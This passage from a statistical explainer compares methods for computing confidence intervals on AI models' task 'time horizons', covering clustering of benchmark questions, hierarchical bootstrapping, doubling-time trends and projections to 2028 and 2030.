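Fieller's method avoids dividing by the slope. For each candidate human time, the researcher tests whether the fitted log-odds differ significantly from zero. The interval contains all the times at which they don't. Its width depends on

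g = (1.96 × standard error of β / β)².

When g is 0.1 and the horizon is at the centre of the data, Fieller's interval is only about 5% wider on the log scale than the delta interval. As g approaches 1, at least one limit tends to infinity or zero. When g is above 1, the slope isn't significantly different from zero, and the method gives no finite interval.

A profile-likelihood interval contains every horizon whose log-likelihood, computed with the best slope for that horizon, is within 1.92 of the maximum. This method also works under separation, where the best slope is infinite and the delta formula fails. For the invented list, g is 0.29 and the three methods give modestly different intervals.

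| Method | 95% interval for the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Delta | 1.6 to 5.8 minutes |
| Profile likelihood | 1.5 to 6.0 minutes |
| Fieller | 1.4 to 6.4 minutes |

In simulations with 10,000 repetitions, the genetics paper *A statistical measure for the skewness of X chromosome inactivation* found that Fieller and likelihood-ratio intervals contained the true ratio about 95% of the time, while delta intervals contained it too often or too rarely in most situations. However, in *An algorithm for computing profile likelihood based pointwise confidence intervals*, the calculation of likelihood intervals often failed to converge with 20 subjects per dose but generally worked well with 50 or more.

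*Effective doses of propofol and oliceridine fumarate for painless hysteroscopy* shows how far the methods can diverge. It estimated the dose of propofol that works for 95% of patients, with g at 0.884. The delta interval was 1.84 to 2.61 mg/kg, and Fieller's was 2.02 to 8.31 mg/kg. The researchers reported the delta interval, partly because no doctor would give 8 mg/kg. But such an absurd upper limit suggests that the data barely constrain the dose, and computing a narrower interval from the same data doesn't add the missing information. Anyone who knows that such doses are impossible can say so separately or put that knowledge into a prior.

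### Why 29,000 questions are not 29,000 observations

The 37 benchmarks used to test GPT-6 Astra contain about 29,000 questions, about 26,000 of them in the short-answer set. If the answers to those 26,000 questions were independent, the formula with a slope of 1 and an average weight of 0.2 would give a 3-minute horizon a confidence interval from 2 minutes 55 seconds to 3 minutes 5 seconds. The real uncertainty is far greater because questions in the same benchmark resemble each other.

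Astra's results on individual benchmarks illustrate this. The table shows medians and 95% intervals from separate fits in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*.

| Benchmark | Questions | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| KenKen | 219 | 15 seconds | 7 to 25 seconds |
| Crosswords | 790 | 28 seconds | 23 to 34 seconds |
| Sudoku | 534 | 1.5 minutes | 1.3 to 1.7 minutes |
| Competition mathematics | 897 | 24 minutes | 17 to 41 minutes |
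| Sabotage detection, actions only | 263 | 2.6 hours | 1.7 to 4.8 hours |

The sudoku and crossword intervals are narrow, but the horizon estimates differ between benchmarks by a factor of more than 600. Testing Astra on another thousand sudoku puzzles would make its sudoku horizon estimate more precise but would add almost no information about its horizon on short-answer questions in general.

Statisticians measure such clustering by the correlation ρ between results in the same cluster. A cluster of m results with correlation ρ is worth

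m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent results. With a correlation of 0.1, a benchmark of 500 questions is worth about 9.8 independent ones, and a benchmark of 5,000 is worth about 10. The value can never exceed 1/ρ, so beyond a certain size only new benchmarks help.

Repeated runs of one question are even more tightly clustered. Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's run sets, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Tasks near the GPT-5 agent's horizon split evenly into those it always solves, never solves and sometimes solves. If it solves the "sometimes" tasks half the time, the correlation between runs is roughly two-thirds. METR now launches six runs per task, which at that correlation provide only as much information as 1.4 independent runs.

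METR (2026) tried a logistic fit that allows for correlated runs, but it assumed a correlation of 0.1, at which six runs give as much information as four independent ones. That correlation looks too low for tasks near GPT-5's horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's item response model estimates a correlation from the data, after allowing for each task's difficulty. The fit then gives less weight to repeated runs of the same model on the same task.

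Agreement between runs of the same task can widen the confidence interval, even for the invented list. If the list's eight runs per task carried no more information than one run, the delta interval would widen from 1.6–5.8 minutes to 0.5–19 minutes. The value of g would be 2.4, so Fieller's method would not exclude any horizon.

### The hierarchical bootstrap

A bootstrap treats the data as a stand-in for the population they came from. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new datasets from the original, with replacement, and measuring how much the result varies. A hierarchical bootstrap resamples at each level of clustering. Ward and colleagues calculated GPT-5.5's interval roughly as follows.

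1. Draw 32 benchmarks at random from the 32 short-answer ones. Because a benchmark can be drawn more than once, about 12 are missing from a typical draw.
2. Within each drawn benchmark, draw as many questions as it contains, again with replacement.
3. For each drawn question, draw eight runs from its eight runs.
4. Vary the human times at random, to allow for errors in them.
5. Fit the logistic curve to the new dataset and record its horizon.
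6. Repeat 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons.

Kwa and colleagues also used 10,000 resamples, but they drew task families first, then tasks, then runs, and did not include the variation in human times. METR recalculates the weights for each resample because a family's weight depends on how many of its tasks are in the data. Its code once omitted this step, and METR used the fix as a test problem for AI agents and contractors. The software's maintainer needed 20 minutes to complete it.

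No step needs a variance formula, and the limits need not be equally far from the estimate. The result depends on which levels the researcher resamples. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on testing agents that operate apps, warns that resampling only the runs dramatically understates uncertainty because it ignores differences in difficulty between scenarios. Astra answered each question once, so resampling only its runs would give an interval of zero width.

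That paper resamples scenarios within each app but keeps the apps fixed, which is right for measuring how well an agent does on those particular apps. Ward and colleagues also resample the benchmarks, treating them as a sample from a wider pool. This makes their interval much wider, but it is the appropriate one for a claim about answer-only ability in general.

The choice of clusters can also make an interval too narrow. For example, the short-answer set includes two versions of the sabotage-detection test. If they count as separate benchmarks, both are missing from only about 13% of resamples, compared with 36% if they count as one. A reader of the June 2026 study suggested treating the two versions as one when testing their influence, and perhaps doing the same with the two A-level benchmarks. Grouping the sabotage versions would probably widen the strongest models' intervals, which depend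 most on the longest tasks.

### Intervals for individual models

METR's confidence intervals have historically extended by a factor of about 2 in each direction, and they have widened as models have approached the top of its task suite. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR originally reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of its researchers said they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

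Answer-only intervals are wider. A reader of the June 2026 study noted that the intervals for frontier models run from about 20 seconds to about an hour, a factor of nearly 200. GPT-5.5's interval spans a factor of 74. If the slope is 1 and the average weight is 0.2, the variance formula gives an interval that wide for only four independent tasks. If the slope is 0.5, it gives the same width for about 17 tasks. The thousands of questions therefore constrain the horizon about as well as a handful of independent tasks would.

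GPT-5.5's interval is also lopsided. The estimate is 3.6 times the lower limit, while the upper limit is 21 times the estimate. This would happen if some resamples produce a shallow curve that reaches 50% only at very long human times. The sabotage test probably contributes, since GPT-5.5 does well on it at lengths where a curve with a 3-minute horizon predicts failure. If the test's two versions count as separate benchmarks, they take up at least two of the 32 places in about 60% of resamples.

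The data thus support the lower limit much better than the upper one. They are hard to reconcile with a horizon of 20 seconds, but they don't rule out one of half an hour.

### What resampling leaves out

A bootstrap measures how much the result changes when the sample changes, but it does not test the assumptions that every resample shares. All 10,000 refits use a logistic curve, so a plateau like the one in METR's data would bias every refit in the same way.

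One reader of METR's results constructed confidence intervals for the horizon without assuming a logistic curve. The reader estimated the success rate at each human completion time using only tasks of similar length, and included in the interval every time at which the data did not rule out a 50% success rate. These intervals were somewhat wider than those from a logistic fit. A logistic fit gives narrower intervals because it also uses tasks far from the horizon, but the added precision is justified only if the curve has the right shape.

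Resampling can't correct a biased choice of tasks either. METR regards its limited selection of tasks as the main source of uncertainty and notes that its intervals already include this. The intervals account for chance variation in which tasks were drawn, but not for a systematic preference in how people choose them. METR's researchers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, and they acknowledge that this could introduce bias.

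As an extreme example, a reader of the answer-only study imagined that 10 of its 32 benchmarks tested whether models had memorised baseball players' birthdays. If a new model learned the birthdays, its horizon would jump. Almost every resample would contain several of those benchmarks, so the interval could be narrow even though the model was no better at reasoning.

Some resamples also give no usable horizon. When Astra's researchers refitted its short-answer results, they discarded 664 of 10,000 resamples because success varied too little between questions to fit a curve. The median horizon in the rest was 7.2 hours, compared with 2.5 hours from the original data. The upper limit was far beyond the longest task. Adding the longer-answer benchmarks reduced the discarded resamples to 214 and gave an upper limit of 1,157 hours.

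Discarding these resamples probably makes the upper limit too low. Astra solves most of the questions, so a resample with little variation is usually one in which it solves nearly everything. If all 214 discarded resamples counted as infinitely long horizons, they would fill most of the top 2.5% of results. Only 36 of the other 9,786 resamples would then exceed the upper limit, instead of about 245.

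The imaginary benchmarks described earlier make the interval finite. The next table shows how the result changes with the number of these benchmarks when the shortest one takes 2 hours.

| Imaginary benchmarks | Median horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no limit |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9.3 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 9.4 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 7.7 to 57 minutes |
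| 20 | 16 minutes | 6.8 to 37 minutes |

The lower limit changes by a factor of about 2, while the upper limit falls from infinity to 37 minutes. The upper limit therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption that Astra would fail these benchmarks. When a reader asked in the comments for evidence of this, the researchers replied that Astra already fails many short puzzles, so it would surely fail some very long ones, and conceded that their approach was "not super principled". It is reasonable to assume that Astra would fail 96-hour tasks without written reasoning, but the number of such benchmarks is arbitrary, and the choice between 3 and 20 changes the upper limit by a factor of 8.

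### From horizons to a doubling time

Researchers estimate the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the line's slope. Ward and colleagues get 373 days for answer-only responses, or 437 days when they measure questions in o3-mini's reasoning tokens. A reader quoted another estimate from the study, based only on questions with measured human times. The table also includes the original trend for METR's agents, which can reason in writing.

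| Data | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, all human times | 373 days | 167 to 691 days | 2.0 times (1.4 to 4.5) |
| Answer-only, measured times | 349 days | 166 to 1,883 days | 2.1 times (1.1 to 4.6) |
| Answer-only, reasoning tokens | 437 days | 341 to 571 days | 1.8 times (1.6 to 2.1) |
| METR's agents, 2019–2025 | 207 days | 166 to 240 days | 3.4 times (2.9 to 4.6) |

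A doubling time has the same weakness as a horizon, because it is calculated by dividing by an uncertain slope. As growth slows towards zero, the doubling time goes to infinity. Growth per year is easier to compare. An upper limit of 1,883 days looks far worse than one of 691, but the corresponding lower limit on growth only falls from 1.4 times a year to 1.1. The questions with measured times support a rise in the horizon but leave open whether it grows by 14% a year or more than quadruples.

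The token trend has a much narrower interval, partly because Ward and colleagues don't model error in the token counts. It still provides some independent support for a doubling time of roughly a year, since it doesn't depend on human times.

Ward and colleagues conclude that answer-only horizons and agents' horizons grew at similar rates until GPT-4, and that agents' horizons have since grown about twice as fast. They attribute the difference to models making better use of written reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but the 182-day doubling time they cite for agents falls within the answer-only interval of 167 to 691 days, so that interval alone can't rule out equally fast growth.

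### How robust the trend is

Ward and colleagues repeated the analysis with various changes to the data. Separate fits for each subject gave doubling times of 246 to 387 days. The trend stayed roughly the same when they dropped any single model, left out one benchmark at a time, or added tasks with longer answers or several turns.

These checks make it unlikely that one odd benchmark or model created the trend. However, leaving out one benchmark is a milder test than a bootstrap that omits about 12. If several benchmarks share a fault, such as human times that Claude Opus 4.7 estimated too high, the others still have it after one is removed. The subject trends also come from the same 14 models, so they don't independently confirm the overall trend.

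The choice of models is another source of uncertainty. Ward and colleagues resample benchmarks, questions and runs, but not models, so their interval describes the trend among those 14 models only. In a sensitivity analysis of when an agent would reach a one-month horizon, Kwa and colleagues resampled tasks, runs and models in turn, and tested various weights and penalties. Their 80% interval for the date was about two years wide. It did not cover possible changes in the trend or differences between test tasks and real work, to which they attributed most of their uncertainty.

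### Why shared errors affect levels more than trends

Errors in different models' estimated horizons tend to go in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues point out that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty, so a suite that happens to contain easy tasks lengthens every model's estimated horizon. Suppose three models released a year apart have true horizons of 45 seconds, 90 seconds and 3 minutes. If all the human times are three times too long, the estimated horizons will be 2 minutes 15 seconds, 4 minutes 30 seconds and 9 minutes, but the estimated doubling time will still be correct, at one year.

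The same logic applies when comparing two models, or one model under two conditions. When errors are shared, two intervals can overlap despite a clear difference. Critics of METR's results have complained that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap in this way, although Sonnet is clearly better. It is better to use the same resampled tasks for both models and calculate an interval for the difference. Astra's researchers did this to test whether adding filler, a string of counting numbers, to the prompt helps. With 500 filler tokens, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by 12.4 percentage points, with an interval of 10.0 to 14.6. Both conditions used the same questions in every resample, so differences in question difficulty cancelled out.

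Errors shared by all the horizons cancel out of the trend only if they change every horizon by the same factor. This seems largely true for METR's agents, since the interval for the doubling time is much narrower than the intervals for individual horizons. METR's task lengths also span a factor of about 10,000, so an error that grows with task length can't change the trend much. It could still distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longest tasks have only estimated times.

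The recent part of the answer-only trend covers a much narrower range. According to one reader's reconstruction, the horizon rose from about 0.9 minutes for GPT-4o to 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 nearly two years later, doubling about every 13 months. If the times for 3-minute questions were overestimated by a factor of two and those for 1-minute questions were correct, the horizon would really have risen from 0.9 to 1.5 minutes, doubling about every 32 months. The interval of 167 to 691 days also suggests that many errors don't cancel. For instance, leaving out the sabotage test should affect strong models much more than weak ones that fail it.

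### Projections to 2028 and 2030

Ward and colleagues extrapolated their central trend to a horizon of about 7 minutes (3,700 tokens) by 2028 and 25 minutes (12,000 tokens) by 2030. They add that even the slow end of their interval, a doubling every 691 days, would give almost 10 minutes by 2030. The fast end, a doubling every 167 days, would give more than 10 hours. A fourfold difference in doubling time thus leads to a more than 60-fold difference in the horizon in less than four years.

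Astra is ahead of the central projection. Its likely horizon in September 2026 is 15 to 40 minutes, which is well above the 7 minutes projected for 2028 and includes the 25 minutes projected for 2030. At the fastest growth rate in the interval, a 3-minute horizon in April would have reached only about 5 minutes by September, which is below even the 8-minute lower end of Astra's plausible range.

Ward and colleagues may still have calculated their interval correctly. A confidence interval for a trend describes the average rate of past growth, not how far a single new model may be from the line or whether the rate will change. According to Forkast, a news site, Astra also uses recurrent depth, a design that lets a network repeat part of its computation before producing a token. Resampling older models could not have predicted such a change.

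Other estimates of AI progress have become outdated just as quickly. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months for horizons on cybersecurity tasks as of February 2026. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated 8 months. By the time of the report, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had significantly outperformed even the 4.7-month trend.

### Measuring a 25-minute horizon

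The June 2026 suite has too few kinds of short-answer task near 25 minutes or above to confirm the 2030 projection based on it. To see how much this matters, suppose a suite has 100 independent tasks centred on 2 minutes, with about two-thirds between 44 seconds and 5.5 minutes. For a model with a 3-minute horizon and a slope of 1, the variance formula gives a delta interval of 1.9 to 4.8 minutes.

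For a model with a 25-minute horizon and the same slope, the interval from the same suite is 5 minutes to 2 hours. The model solves most of the tasks, so the average weight drops from 0.20 to 0.08. The horizon is also far from the centre of the data, so the slope term accounts for about four-fifths of the variance. This interval is too narrow because g is 0.58. Fieller's method gives about 10 minutes to more than 100 hours, which resembles Astra's real results before the researchers added imaginary benchmarks.

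With 100 independent tasks centred on 25 minutes instead, the interval would be about 16 to 39 minutes. The tasks would have to be of many different kinds, because 100 questions from one benchmark would give only as much information as about 9 independent tasks, even if the correlation between them were just 0.1.
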